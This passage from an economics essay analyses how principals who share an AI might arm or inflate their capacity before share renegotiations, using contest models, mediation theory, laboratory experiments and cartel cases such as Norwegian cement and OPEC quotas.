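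The incentive to arm returns when a principal can get more than its fixed share. Suppose the treaty lets it claim its outside option whenever that exceeds 50. At the same cost per unit, raising the option from 20 to 60 would cost 12 and leave the principal with 48, less than the 50 it started with. It would have to raise the option to about 63 to come out ahead. A fixed share with a guaranteed minimum thus removes the reward for small build-ups but not for very large ones. The main concern would be a principal that is close to being able to run a comparable AI alone.

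When the principals' outside options add up to the whole value of the shared AI, only one division is acceptable, and it gives each principal exactly what its outside option is worth. If they add up to more than that, no agreement can hold. Either could happen because national AI programmes or weapons stockpiles had grown, or because the shared AI had become less useful than its members expected.

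If a fight would leave a fraction φ of the prize and the first party would win with probability p, the first party accepts any share of at least φp, and the second accepts giving it at most 1 − φ(1 − p). With φ = 0.8 and p = 0.6, both accept a first-party share between 48% and 68%, which includes an even split. With p = 0.7, the range is 56% to 76%, so the first party rejects an even split. If a fight would destroy at least half of the prize, both accept an even split whatever their chances of winning. If it would destroy nothing, they accept only shares equal to those chances.

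These ranges take arms as given. Garfinkel and colleagues also asked whether either party would secretly plan to arm more and fight, and found that a very low threat weight can fail to prevent this. When φ is above one half, peace requires λ to be at least 1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ)). For φ = 0.8 the minimum is 0.2, at which each party builds 5 and ends with 45. A party that instead builds 15 and fights wins three times out of four and can expect 0.75 × 80 − 15 = 45, the same as it gets by settling. With λ = 0, neither side would have any arms, and the first to build even a token force could take the 80 that survived.

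That makes some arming look necessary, at a cost of 10 in this case. If a fight would destroy only a tenth of the prize, the minimum rises to 0.4 and the cost to 20. But the result relies heavily on the feature of the ratio formula that Hirshleifer considered a flaw. States that share an AI would already have armies and intelligence services, built for other reasons, that could deter such an attack, so their minimum is probably lower than the formula gives.

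With more than two principals, a group can also leave together. Suppose three principals share an AI worth 100 equally, so that any two of them have 66.7. A pair that could get 60 on its own has no reason to leave, but if it could get 80, the third principal has to accept 20 or less to keep the pair from leaving. If every pair could get more than 66.7, no division satisfies all three pairs, so a rule that ignores threats has no stable division to choose. MacAskill's nine founders could form 510 smaller groups, counting single members, and a stable division would have to satisfy each of them.

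Models differ in how they count what these groups could do. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every group chooses a joint threat, and the settlement reflects those threats through a rule closely related to the Shapley value (which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join). Ray and Vohra (2024) derived a solution that treats group threats as constraints, so what a group could get by leaving is not subtracted before the parties divide the gains, as an ordinary threat payoff would be. Under the second approach, groups would have less reason to build capacity before a reset if they would still be better off inside the agreement after building it.

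### Solutions built to resist threats

Some theorists have looked for a bargaining rule under which the ability to do harm brings no advantage. One result is the ROSE value, which is easiest to understand when only one side has a decision to make and the other can only offer payment.

Suppose the second principal controls a supply of chips. If it gives them to the shared AI, the two principals get 100 in total, of which 30 goes to the second directly. If it keeps the chips, it gets 40 and the first principal gets 20. If it wrecks the shared data centres, it gets 35 and the first gets nothing. Under Nash's formula, the second principal threatens to wreck the data centres and gets 67.5. It would get 60 if it could only threaten to keep the chips. Under the ROSE value it gets 40, the most it could have got by simply maximising its own payoff. The first principal pays it 10 to supply the chips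 and keeps 60.

When both sides have decisions to make, each side in the calculation moves first in turn, against a partner that pursues its own interests, and the results are averaged. A weapon that harms the partner without benefiting its owner leaves both payoffs unchanged, however powerful it is, so no principal would have a reason to build one before a reset.

The ROSE value protects only partly against threats. If using a weapon would gain its owner 10 and reduce the target's payoff by 100, the owner can still get 10 for leaving it unused, compared with the 55 it could gain under Nash's formula. More importantly, the ROSE value takes account of what a party could do for its own benefit, so a rival AI programme that raised the second principal's 40 to 50 would also raise that principal's payment. Spending could therefore move from weapons to separate AI systems, which would leave some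 of the waste and could add to the risks of a race.

It can also discourage useful investment. A baker with no other use for a loaf he has already baked would receive almost nothing for it, even if the customer valued it highly, so he would need to agree on a price before buying the flour. A principal would want the same kind of agreement before building a data centre useful only to the shared AI.

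A principal can resist unfair demands without an agreed formula. If it considers 50 each to be fair, it can accept less only if its partner also gets less than 50. It might accept 48 for itself and 49 for its partner, but refuse 45 and 55. A partner then gains nothing by demanding more. The method loses some value whenever the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair, and it only works if the partner believes that the principal would turn down 45.

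### When nobody can see the other side's capacity

In all of these models, each party knows how strong the other is. Principals could hide much of their AI capacity, since a copied model or a private training run is harder to count than a tank division. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models bargaining between two parties that arm in secret. Each decides whether to pay a fixed cost to become strong. Both then make demands, and if the demands add up to more than the prize, the parties fight.

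Lasting peace is impossible in this setting because neither side can see whether the other has armed. If both were sure that nobody would fight, each would save resources by not arming. But if neither armed, each would gain by arming secretly and overpowering the other. So each arms with some probability, and there is some chance of war.

Suppose the prize is 100, a war destroys a fifth of it, arming costs 14, and an armed party beats an unarmed one seven times out of eight. Without talks, the paper's formulas give each party a 60% chance of arming. Two unarmed parties split the prize evenly, and an armed party gets 70 against an unarmed one. War breaks out whenever both are armed, which happens 36% of the time. Each party ends with 38 on average, whether it arms or not.

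If the two sides can talk directly before making their demands, they can tell each other how strong they are and, when both are armed, sometimes agree on an even split. If they agree in 8% of the cases where both are armed, and neither changes how often it arms, the chance of war falls to 33%. But the talks make arming safer, because two armed parties no longer always go to war, while an unarmed party gains nothing from them. Each side therefore arms more often, 65% of the time, and the chance of war rises to 39%. Both end up slightly worse off, at 37.

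Meirowitz and colleagues proved that direct talks encourage more arming whenever they make peace more likely for a given level of arming, provided that the cost of arming is neither very low nor very high. War is the only penalty for being armed in their model, so anything that makes war less likely without helping the unarmed encourages more arming.

A suitable mediator avoids this. Each party privately tells the mediator whether it is armed, and the mediator then proposes a division. In the same example, the best mediator usually proposes 70 and 30 when only one side is armed, but in about 7% of those cases it proposes an even split. It also proposes an even split in about 12% of the cases where both sides are armed. An armed party that receives this proposal can work out that there is a two-thirds probability that its partner is armed. Fighting would also bring it 50 on average, so it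 accepts. It would refuse if it knew that its partner was unarmed, because it could then expect 70 from a fight.

Unarmed parties therefore do better than they could in direct talks, and armed parties do no better than they would by fighting. Each side arms 53% of the time and ends with about 40, and the chance of war falls to 25%. The mediator achieves this while trying only to settle the current dispute, since the parties have already armed when it arrives. In the model, no institution could do better unless it had its own intelligence on the parties or money to pay them.

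The mediator has to keep each party's report of its strength secret from the other. Its proposals can reveal who is armed in some cases but not all, because an armed party that is offered an even split must remain unsure of its partner's strength. The mediator must also be willing to abandon the talks, which it does here in about 88% of cases when both sides report being armed. If it always found a compromise, unarmed parties would claim to be armed and ask for more. Meirowitz and colleagues interviewed Gianluca Esposito, an experienced mediator from the Council of Europe, who agreed that a credible threat to quit matters a great deal.

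Such a mediator would be hard to provide for a shared AI. The principals might have spies inside the mediator's office, and few governments would want it to quit talks over a system they all depended on. The results still hold if the mediator might be unable to quit or the parties might resume talks without it, as long as the chance of this isn't too large.

Protecting the parties from the consequences of failure can also backfire. *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2022) found that interventions which indiscriminately make war less destructive increase the probability of conflict. A backup that kept the shared AI running through a breakdown would be valuable in itself, but it might also make a breakdown more likely by making it less frightening.

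Inspection would deal with secrecy more directly, and outside auditors already assess the production capacity of members of OPEC+, the group of oil producers. But visible arms can also be bargaining tools. In Jackson and Morelli (2007), *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, countries observe each other's arms before deciding whether to fight. A better chance of a binding settlement makes peace more likely but can leave countries worse off overall, because they arm to improve their bargaining positions or to match a rival. Audits would make it harder for a principal to exaggerate its capacity. If λ stayed high, audits would also assure the principal that any real capacity it built would count towards its share.

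## Laboratory experiments on arming and bargaining

How much a reset would waste depends on how much the parties spend to improve their shares and how much that spending improves them. The models derive both by assuming that everyone calculates correctly. Experimenters have measured them separately, mostly with students who play for real money. In a laboratory, experimenters know exactly what the prize is worth, what each person would get without an agreement, and what everyone spent. The students spend more in contests than the models predict, but make less use of a strong bargaining position than predicted.

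### Overspending in contests

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test of the basic contest in 1989. Pairs of subjects spent money for a chance to win $8, and each person's chance equaled their share of the total spending. In equilibrium each would spend $2. On average they spent significantly more, and the amounts varied widely from person to person.

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments of this kind with evenly matched players. Subjects overspent significantly in 28 of them. The median excess over the prediction was 72%, and in some experiments the average subject lost money. For two equal principals and an AI worth 100, an excess of 72% would mean spending 43 each instead of 25, leaving each with a net gain of 7.

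The excess is usually smaller with only two players. Sheremeta predicts about 22% when two players each have a budget equal to the prize, based on a regression across the 30 experiments. Lim and colleagues found that the excess rose from 30% with two players to 61% with four and 230% with nine. If nine equal principals overspent by 230%, they would spend 293 in total on an AI worth 100. Governments would presumably stop before spending that much, but the pattern suggests that a reset with many members could waste more than the models predict.

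Mistakes probably explain part of the overspending. A subject who doesn't understand the game might pick any amount between zero and the whole budget. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four who competed for a prize of 120, where equilibrium spending is 22.5 each. Someone who chose at random would spend 30 on average with a budget of 60, and 20 with a budget of 40. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0. The size of the budget clearly mattered, although a calculating player would have ignored it. This doesn't prove that subjects chose at random. The two experiments without significant overspending also had low spending limits, 24 for a prize of 32 in one and 20 for a prize of 72 in the other.

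A treaty limit on threat capacity might therefore save money even if it were well above what a calculating principal would build. In Sheremeta's experiment, lowering the budget from 60 to 40 cut spending by 28%, though both budgets were large enough for the equilibrium amount. But a smaller budget also makes subjects poorer, which could change their behaviour in other ways. Overspending also may not keep rising with the budget. In a comment on the survey, Chowdhury and Moffatt contrast the survey's linear relationship between budget and overspending with an experiment by Baik and colleagues, in which overspending rose with the budget and then fell. If so, very rich principals might overspend less than moderately rich ones.

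Many people also like to win. After 30 rounds of another experiment, Sheremeta asked subjects how much they would spend in a contest for a prize of zero. More than 40% spent something, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more when there was a prize to win. States might spend money for the prestige of leading in AI, though the experiment only measured individuals.

Fear of a partner's spending does not explain overspending well, because in the basic model the best reply to a partner that overspends is to spend slightly less than the equilibrium amount. Subjects still spent too much in experiments where they saw their partner's spending before choosing their own.

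Most of these contests were lotteries in which one player won everything, whereas principals at a reset would divide shares in the AI. With no outright winner, the pleasure of winning may matter less. Principals would also face the same partners each time and might learn to limit their arming together. In Sheremeta's regression, subjects who kept the same opponents overspent slightly less, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

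### Guns and butter in the laboratory

In those contests the prize stayed the same however much people spent. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects to test the guns-and-butter model, in which arming also reduces what there is to divide. The results supported Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the poorer side catches up by arming more heavily.

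Durham and colleagues also describe a limit to this prediction in *The Paradox of Power* (2008): if conflict is decisive enough (a high enough m), the richer side gains ground instead. Suppose two principals start with 70 and 30 units of resources. With m = 1, they end up with equal amounts of butter. With m = 4, the poorer principal puts all 30 units into guns and would build more if it could. The richer one builds about 38 and takes 71% of the butter, roughly its original share of the resources. With any higher m, it would end up relatively richer than it began.

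When members share an AI, the poorer ones may therefore be the most eager to arm before a reset, as long as a small lead in capacity doesn't decide the whole outcome. A voting rule with sharp thresholds would make it easier for rich members to outspend them.

### Bargaining with unequal outside options

Overspending on threat capacity would matter less if that capacity gained its holder little in the talks. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) measured how much people benefit from a better outside option when they bargain. Their 176 subjects, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, first spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers. Each completed string added 15p to the subject's outside option, the amount they would receive if the talks failed. Pairs then bargained over £10, with each person knowing both outside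 options.

Some subjects got shorter strings, so their outside options grew faster. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person's outside option exceeded £5, so that person would lose money by accepting an even split. Half of the sessions used free negotiation, in which either person could make offers for two minutes. In the other half, the two people each made a single demand simultaneously, and both got only their outside options if the demands totaled more than £10.

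In free negotiation, the outside options averaged £4.30 for the stronger person and £2.59 for the weaker one. Splitting the surplus, as standard theory predicts, would give the stronger person about £5.86. When pairs reached agreement, the stronger person got £5.60 on average.

Anbarci and Feltovich also estimated how strongly people's demands responded to the two outside options. A response of 100% would match the theory, and 0% would mean the outside options had no effect.

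| Form of bargaining | Response when both outside options were below half | Response when one was above half |
|---|---|---|
| One demand each, made at the same time | 27% | 70% |
| Free negotiation | 67% | 82% |

The attraction of an even split explains much of this pattern. When neither outside option exceeded half the money, pairs split it evenly in 42% of the agreements they reached by free negotiation and 54% of those reached through single demands. When one person's outside option exceeded half, these figures fell to 8% and 5%. People may choose an even split because they think it is fair or because it is the easiest division to agree on, and the experiment doesn't separate the two reasons. An even split is especially useful when each person can make only one demand and a mismatch leaves both worse off.

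Other experiments have found similar results. In 2013 Anbarci and Feltovich assigned outside options at random, between 5% and 45% of the money. Outcomes responded to these options about 60% as much as predicted in free negotiation and 40% as much with single demands. In the studies by other researchers that they review, the response was between 45% and 88% of the prediction. A later comparison by Feltovich found a slightly larger response when subjects earned their outside options, as might be expected if people press harder for a reward they have worked for.

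Talks at a reset would look more like free negotiation than like a single demand, so the higher figures are probably more relevant. They fall between the predictions of two models. Muthoo's account of the house sale implies no response until an outside option beats the existing deal, while splitting the surplus implies a full response. The subjects responded to options worth less than an even split, but not fully. When the option was worth more than half, their response in free negotiation was close enough to 100% that the experiment couldn't rule out a full response. As with a fixed share and a guaranteed minimum, the reward is greatest for a principal that can nearly manage without the others.

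It is less clear what would replace the even split in a group of unequal members. Few people would regard a ninth each as the natural outcome for the founders in MacAskill's plan. Members might default to their existing shares, which would favour the status quo, or they might disagree about whether to allocate shares by country, population or contribution. If they had no obvious compromise, outside options could matter more than they did in Aberdeen.

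### Does weak bargaining cancel out heavy spending?

In the example at the start, a principal paid 6 to raise its outside option from 20 to 40 and gained 10 in the talks. Assuming that its own outside option has half of the total effect, it would gain only 6.7 with a response of 67%, for a net gain of 0.7. With a response of 27%, it would gain 2.7, for a net loss of 3.3. People who foresaw how they would bargain would often find such a build-up barely worthwhile.

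The same adjustment reduces spending in the basic contest. A response of 67% is like a threat weight λ of 0.67, so two equal principals sharing an AI worth 100 would each spend 17 instead of 25. They would each spend 22 if they overspent by 30%, as Lim and colleagues' pairs did, and 29 if they overspent by 72%. With a response of 27%, these three figures would be 7, 9 and 12. The weaker response and the overspending partly cancel out, and total waste could be between about 14 and 58.

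This calculation combines results from different people in different games. It also assumes that people who expect a smaller reward reduce their spending in proportion, even though subjects in contest experiments spend money trying to win prizes worth nothing. If principals armed first and discovered only during the talks that their partners expected an even split, they would already have spent the money.

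Subjects in the Aberdeen experiment built their own outside options by typing strings before they bargained. In half of the rounds they did the same typing without bargaining afterwards, and each string paid 15p. In the bargaining rounds, a string was worth at most half as much in theory, and less than that in practice. Anbarci and Feltovich looked for a drop in effort in the bargaining rounds and found only weak evidence of one, which suggests that the lower return didn't discourage these subjects much.

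However, subjects who have to sit in a laboratory for five minutes anyway give up little by typing, whereas chips and missiles are expensive and use money a government could spend on something else. A closer test would let subjects buy capacity out of their own earnings, bargain with it, and then repeat both stages on known dates. Most contest experiments leave out bargaining, though one by Kimbrough and Sheremeta includes it.

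### When people fight instead of settling

So far the parties have kept bargaining, however much they armed. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested whether 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, would rather fight once than keep paying for arms.

In each round, two students had a prize of 100 between them, and each had to pay 30 for arms. If both chose to settle, each got half the prize, for a net gain of 20. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 of the prize and a random draw picked the winner. In any later rounds, the winner received the full 100 without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing. The students made one choice at the start, which applied to all later rounds.

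McBride and Skaperdas varied the chance that each round would lead to another. The next table shows what happened.

| Chance of another round | Expected gain to each if both settle | Expected gain to each if they fight | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

More than a quarter of the choices were to fight even when there were no future rounds and fighting made both people worse off. Because either person could start a fight, only about half of the pairs settled. With a longer future, most students chose to fight, as the model predicts, but about a third still chose to settle, possibly because they disliked the risk.

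This reverses the usual pattern, in which people cooperate more when they expect to meet again because cheating can be punished later. Here the loser is eliminated and cannot retaliate, so the winner never needs to arm again.

The cost of arms determines when fighting is the better choice. With the costs in the experiment, a calculating player does better by fighting once the chance of another round exceeds one third. The threshold is also one third in the earlier example, where a war destroys a fifth of the prize and each side spends 20. If each side spent only 5 per round, the threshold would rise to two thirds. A settlement rule that discouraged arming would therefore also make a single decisive fight less tempting, at least among principals strong enough to deter a surprise attack.

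Another reset would be likely under most treaties, so it matters a great deal whether one fight could end the rivalry. A state that lost control of a shared data centre could still build another AI or retaliate in some other way, but a company whose partners had cut it off from chips might not be able to. The damage from a fight might also depend on how heavily the parties had armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on an earlier version of this experiment, adds that assumption to the model and concludes that it makes cooperation more likely.

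A party that expects to become weaker can also be tempted to fight. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students bargain over a prize while the balance of power shifted. One student proposed a division, and a second could accept or reject it. If the second student rejected it, each paid a fifth of the prize's value, and a lottery decided who kept the whole prize in that round and every later one. The second student had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30% after that.

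If the chance of each further round was 30%, that student should have accepted an offer of 73% of the prize or more. If it was 70%, the student should have rejected any first offer, because even the whole prize for one round couldn't make up for many rounds of bargaining from a weaker position, and the stronger student had no way to promise better terms later.

The students learned this only gradually. The first time through, they rejected first offers equally often in both versions. The second time, they rejected 63% when the future was long and 51% when it was short, a difference that could still be due to chance. The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 70% of the prize, of which they rejected 61% when the future was long and 35% when it was short. The theory predicts that people will accept almost all such offers when the future is short, so the 35% rejection rate is well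 above the prediction.

A principal that can't add AI capacity as fast as its partner might see the next reset in the same way. It could do better by breaking up the arrangement now, while it still has a good chance of winning, than by waiting for worse terms. The partner could try to reassure it by promising to keep the old shares, but the purpose of a reset is to reopen them. McBride and Skaperdas did not let subjects choose how much to arm, and neither did Tingley, so their results concern the decision to fight after capacity has been built or has shifted.

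### Students and governments

The stakes in these experiments were small. McBride and Skaperdas paid subjects about $30 for 75 minutes, and Tingley's students earned $17 or $24 for about an hour, depending on the version. Subjects in contest experiments often spend money that the experimenter has just given them. A government that wasted half the value of a shared AI would have to explain the loss to voters or a finance ministry, so it might check its calculations more carefully than the subjects did. But the officials who order the weapons don't pay for them, so they might also spend more carelessly.

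In most contest experiments, the effects of spending also last only one round, and everyone starts the next with a new budget. But missiles, factories and trained engineers last for years, so a principal that armed for one reset would still have much of its capacity at the next. That could save it from paying again, or it could make its partners build more to catch up. An experiment that ends within two hours provides little evidence about which is more likely.

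Experience seems to bring people's behavior closer to what the theory predicts. In a separate test, those of Tingley's subjects who had just heard a lecture on repeated games made higher first offers and seemed more likely to reject first offers, although the second difference was small and uncertain. In Aberdeen, subjects also tended to respond more strongly to outside options as the session went on. Professional negotiators might therefore exploit a strong position more fully than students do, in which case the even split would protect weaker principals less.

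Tingley saw no clear reason why political leaders would react to a longer future in the opposite way from students. That is a reasonable argument for expecting the effect to have the same direction in leaders, but not the same size. Leaders also negotiate in public, on behalf of people who may see a concession as a humiliation, while most of these students never learned whom they were facing.

Principals might also ask AI systems to plan their spending or negotiate for them. Good advice could remove overspending that comes from mistakes. It could also make principals less willing to accept an even split when their outside options would get them more, which would raise the return to arming. Both changes would move behaviour closer to the models' predictions.

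## Observed behaviour: cartels that divided quotas by capacity

A cartel is a group of producers who limit competition among themselves, often by agreeing how much each may sell. Several cartels have based these quotas on production capacity, so a member could increase its share of the joint profit by building more capacity. Members knew more about the return to building than principals at a reset would, because in the purest cases the quota rule itself turned capacity into shares, with a threat weight λ of 1.

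### Kilns built for a quota

Norwegian cement makers formed a cartel in 1923, after their capacity had grown to almost twice domestic demand and a price war had broken out. From 1928 three firms sold all their cement through a joint sales office, which decided how much to sell in Norway. Each firm's quota of those sales equalled its share of total Norwegian capacity. The agreement put no limit on capacity, and the firms exported whatever the office didn't sell at home. Because the cartel was legal, it left unusually good records, which Röller and Steen (2005) used in *On the Workings of a Cartel* to work out how the quota rule affected the firms.

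After the Second World War, the Norwegian government rationed equipment imports, and firms needed permission to expand. These controls ended by the mid-1950s. Between 1955 and 1968, production rose 150% while Norwegian consumption rose only 50%. Exports reached 828,000 tonnes in 1968, about as much as the industry had produced in 1955.

A kiln could pay for itself even if the firm expected to export its cement at a loss, because it also raised the firm's quota at home. In Röller and Steen's model, equal firms expand until

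c − R = (1 − s) × (D/Q) × (P − R)

where c is the full cost of a tonne, including the kiln, R is the world price, P is the Norwegian price, s is each firm's share of capacity, and D/Q is the fraction of production sold in Norway. The left side is the loss on one more exported tonne. The right side is what the firm gains from the larger quota. Suppose the Norwegian price is 500 kroner, the world price is 250 and a tonne costs 350. Three equal firms then expand until they export 40% of their cement. On every 100 tonnes, they earn 9,000 kroner at home and lose 4,000 abroad. This is the basic contest with m = 1, where the prize is the extra revenue from selling in Norway.

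Firms rarely publish the cost of producing one more tonne, so Röller and Steen estimated it by putting the actual prices, sales and exports into the formula and solving for c. The result was above the world price every year, which would mean that the exports never covered the full cost of making them. But the formula gives that result whenever cement is more expensive in Norway than abroad, so it is not independent evidence of a loss.

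Accounting records provide a better check. The estimate of c had a correlation of 0.96 with what the firms spent per tonne on wages, energy and materials. Both series were falling, which exaggerates the match, and the correlation between their yearly changes was only 0.59. The records exclude the cost of the kilns, so they support the estimate's movements better than its level.

Steen and Sørgard (1996), in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market*, tested a model on data from 1927 to 1982 and, like Röller and Steen, concluded that the sharing agreement best explains the expansion. The firms probably didn't expand because they overestimated demand. In 1957 one of them forecast that Norwegian consumption would reach 1.35 million tonnes in 1967, and the actual figure was 1.358 million. Deterring new competitors is also a less likely motive, because a tariff and high freight rates already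 protected the Norwegian market, so there was less entry to deter. Röller and Steen argue that cement makers elsewhere in Europe would have had the same motive yet expanded much later, but the danger of entry could have differed between countries, which weakens their argument.

It is less clear why the agreement had no such effect in the 1930s, when exports fell from more than half of production to about a tenth. The firms had started with far too much capacity, so they may have had no need to add any. Kilns also became much larger after the war. The two largest that the firms installed in 1966 and 1967 could together have supplied almost three quarters of Norwegian demand, so some of the surplus may have come from firms modernising separately. The sharing rule still explains the timing best, because the expansion began once the state stopped restricting it.

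Röller and Steen estimate that the three firms earned 189 million kroner less between 1955 and 1968 than a single monopolist would have, but 669 million more than they would have by competing. The cartel therefore lost about 22% of what it could have gained over competition over the whole period, and 31% in 1968. Norwegian customers, however, gained 285 million kroner from lower prices, because the sales office had so much cement that it could otherwise only export cheaply that it sold more at home than a monopolist would have.

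The firms cooperated closely in other ways, but they did not agree to limit capacity. One had a better port for exporting, so another supplied some of its Norwegian customers and compensated it for exporting more. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009) quotes a study of their renegotiation in the early 1960s, which found much dissatisfaction with the lack of coordination over new capacity. The firms quickly saw how much they could gain from a merger, but instead they signed another agreement in 1962, which ran until the end of 1968, and kept adding capacity. They merged when that agreement was about to expire, and the new company closed the excess capacity during the 1970s.

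A merger removed the incentive to build capacity for a larger quota, because there was no longer anyone to take quota from. Companies that share an AI might also merge if competition law allowed it, but states could hardly do so.

### Coal mines built for votes

The German coal cartel of the 1920s resembled a reset even more closely. Technical experts periodically measured each member's productive capacity, which determined its production quota and its votes in the cartel's general assembly. According to a 1932 account that Steen and Sørgard quote, the members tried hard to expand. Their capacity eventually exceeded their highest production during the boom by about 25%.

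The coal cartel's agreement reset votes by capacity at regular intervals, and members responded by building more capacity. But quotas and votes rose together, so the case can't show whether members would have built as much for votes alone. Coal quotas brought in money immediately, whereas votes over an AI's goals would matter only as far as they changed what the AI did.

German iron producers expanded far beyond need under similar quotas, and Röller and Steen mention Japanese cartels of the 1950s and 1960s that had the same problem. Economists tend to cite these cartels because they illustrate overbuilding, so these examples do not show how often capacity quotas cause it.

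### Oil reserves that grew on paper

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets production quotas for its member states. During the 1980s, five Gulf members reported far larger oil reserves than before. Ali Hussain, who worked in OPEC's economics department until 1986, put the total increase at 237 billion barrels in *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). The geologist Colin Campbell compared the figures before and after the revisions in *Just how much oil does the Middle East really have* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). The two men disagree about most of the dates, and Campbell's increase for Iraq is almost twice Hussain's.

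| Country | Reserves before and after, in billions of barrels (Campbell) | Year (Campbell) | Increase in billions of barrels, and year (Hussain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 64 to 90 | 1985 | 26 in 1984 |
| United Arab Emirates (Campbell gives Abu Dhabi only) | 31 to 92 | 1988 | 64 in 1986 |
| Iran | 49 to 93 | 1988 | 34 in 1986 |
| Iraq | 47 to 100 | 1988 | 28 in 1987 |
| Saudi Arabia | 170 to 258 | 1990 | 85 in 1988 |

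Hussain, who spent years at OPEC, wrote that a country's reserves partly determined its quota at the time. The order of events is consistent with this. Kuwait was the first to raise its reported reserves, and it raised them again in 1987, to 92 billion barrels. In Campbell's account, Abu Dhabi then reported the same number, Iran reported one billion more, and Iraq reported a round 100 billion. The reported reserves of the Neutral Zone, an oil-producing area that Kuwait and Saudi Arabia share, did not increase in this way. Campbell presumes that the two owners had no common motive to raise the figure.

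He also offers an explanation that involves less fabrication. Kuwait may have switched from reporting the oil it had left to reporting all the oil it had ever found. It had pumped about 21.5 billion barrels by 1984, and adding these to the remaining 64 billion gives nearly 86 billion, close to 90. A change of definition would also explain why reported reserves then barely moved. Kuwait reported 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002 while producing almost 8 billion in total. But it doesn't explain why one country after another would change its definition within a few years, whereas competition for quotas does.

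It is unclear how much the quotas mattered. Luciani (2008), in *Oil Reserves and Transparency in the Gulf*, warned that quotas were not necessarily proportional to reserves. Colgan (2013) found that OPEC members often exceeded their quotas and, after controlling for other factors, did not produce significantly less oil than other countries. If quotas seldom restrained production, a larger quota was worth less. But a government could raise its reserve figure with almost no effort, so even a small chance of a larger quota could have made doing so worthwhile.

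Competition for quotas was probably a major reason for the revisions, but the case is circumstantial because it relies on motive and timing rather than on a published formula showing how much quota each extra barrel of reserves brought. Hussain and Campbell were also warning that oil production might soon peak, which gave them a reason to emphasise doubtful reserves.

Much of the added oil may well exist. Tippee (2010), in *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*, noted that if 30% of OPEC's reserves were "political", Kuwait's would still last 117 years at recent rates of production. He was writing after another round of increases, in which Iraq raised its stated reserves from 115 to 143 billion barrels and Iran raised its own from 138 to 150 billion within days. Iraq had no quota then, but it could expect the other members to want it to accept one.

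### Building capacity and overstating it

OPEC's members could revise their reserve figures without drilling a well, whereas the Norwegian firms had to pay for their kilns. Principals who only exaggerated their capacity at a reset would waste little and could still change the shares, at least until their partners exaggerated too.

If quotas had been exactly proportional to reserves, Campbell's figures for the five countries imply that Kuwait's first revision would have raised its share from 18% to 23%. After all five had revised their figures, its share would have been 14%, less than it started with. Abu Dhabi would have gained the most, from 9% to 14%, because it had the lowest figure at the start and then claimed as much as Kuwait. The countries would have redistributed the quotas with almost no effort, but not by any standard that anyone could defend as fair. Outsiders would also have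 lost a useful measure of how much oil there was.

A member's choice between the two depends partly on what the others can verify. The cement firms ran their kilns at full capacity and exported the surplus, so their partners could see how much they were able to make. An OPEC member would break its quota if it pumped at full capacity to show how much it could produce. Reserves are even harder to verify because, as Luciani points out, an outside expert has to rely on information that only the producer has.

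Audits could push members from overstating their capacity towards building it, which would reduce false claims but increase waste.

### OPEC+ decides to audit its members

OPEC+ consists of OPEC and other producers, including Russia. Its members argued for years about their baselines, the production levels from which the group calculates quotas. Countries that had added capacity wanted higher baselines, while some African members whose capacity had declined resisted cuts to theirs. Angola left in 2024 after receiving a lower production target than it had requested.

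On 30 November 2025, Opec+ agreed to base its 2027 production baselines on audits of each member's "maximum sustainable capacity". According to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), this capacity is the average output that a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance. Members can have their capacity reassessed every year. A US consultancy would assess most countries, and a non-US firm would assess Russia and Venezuela. Iran's baseline would instead be its average production from August to October 2026.

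The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said of the new system, "The process rewards those who invest in their upstream," meaning finding and producing oil. The assessments would take planned drilling and new projects into account. He considered the reward an advantage, and it may be one for a group worried about future supply, but the same incentive led Norwegian firms to build too many kilns.

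Bousso (2025), in *New OPEC+ quotas ignite spending surge*, reported that every member's quota for 2027 would be the same percentage of its capacity. Suppose one member has 5 million barrels a day of the group's 50 million in capacity, and the group decides to produce 45 million. The member's quota is 4.5 million. If it adds half a million barrels a day of capacity and total production stays the same, its quota rises by 0.4 million and the other members' quotas fall by the same total. The group sells no more oil and has another half a million barrels a day of idle capacity.

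Bousso expected the rule to prompt heavy investment, especially in countries where oil is cheap to extract. Saudi Arabia's national company can produce a barrel for about $2, while Nigeria and Kazakhstan would need more time and money to expand because their fields are offshore or difficult. The rule favours whoever can add capacity most cheaply, as in the contest with unequal costs.

There is little evidence so far that the rule caused any particular investment. Abu Dhabi's national oil company announced a five-year, $150 billion spending plan on 24 November 2025, six days before the decision. Kuwait and Iraq also had expansion targets already. The members had discussed the mechanism for several months, so some may have planned with it in mind, but countries that can produce oil cheaply have many other reasons to increase production.

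### The United Arab Emirates leaves

On 28 April 2026, before the result of the audit was known, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. According to the official statement in WAM's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC and OPEC+* (2026), the decision followed a review of the country's production policy and its current and future capacity.

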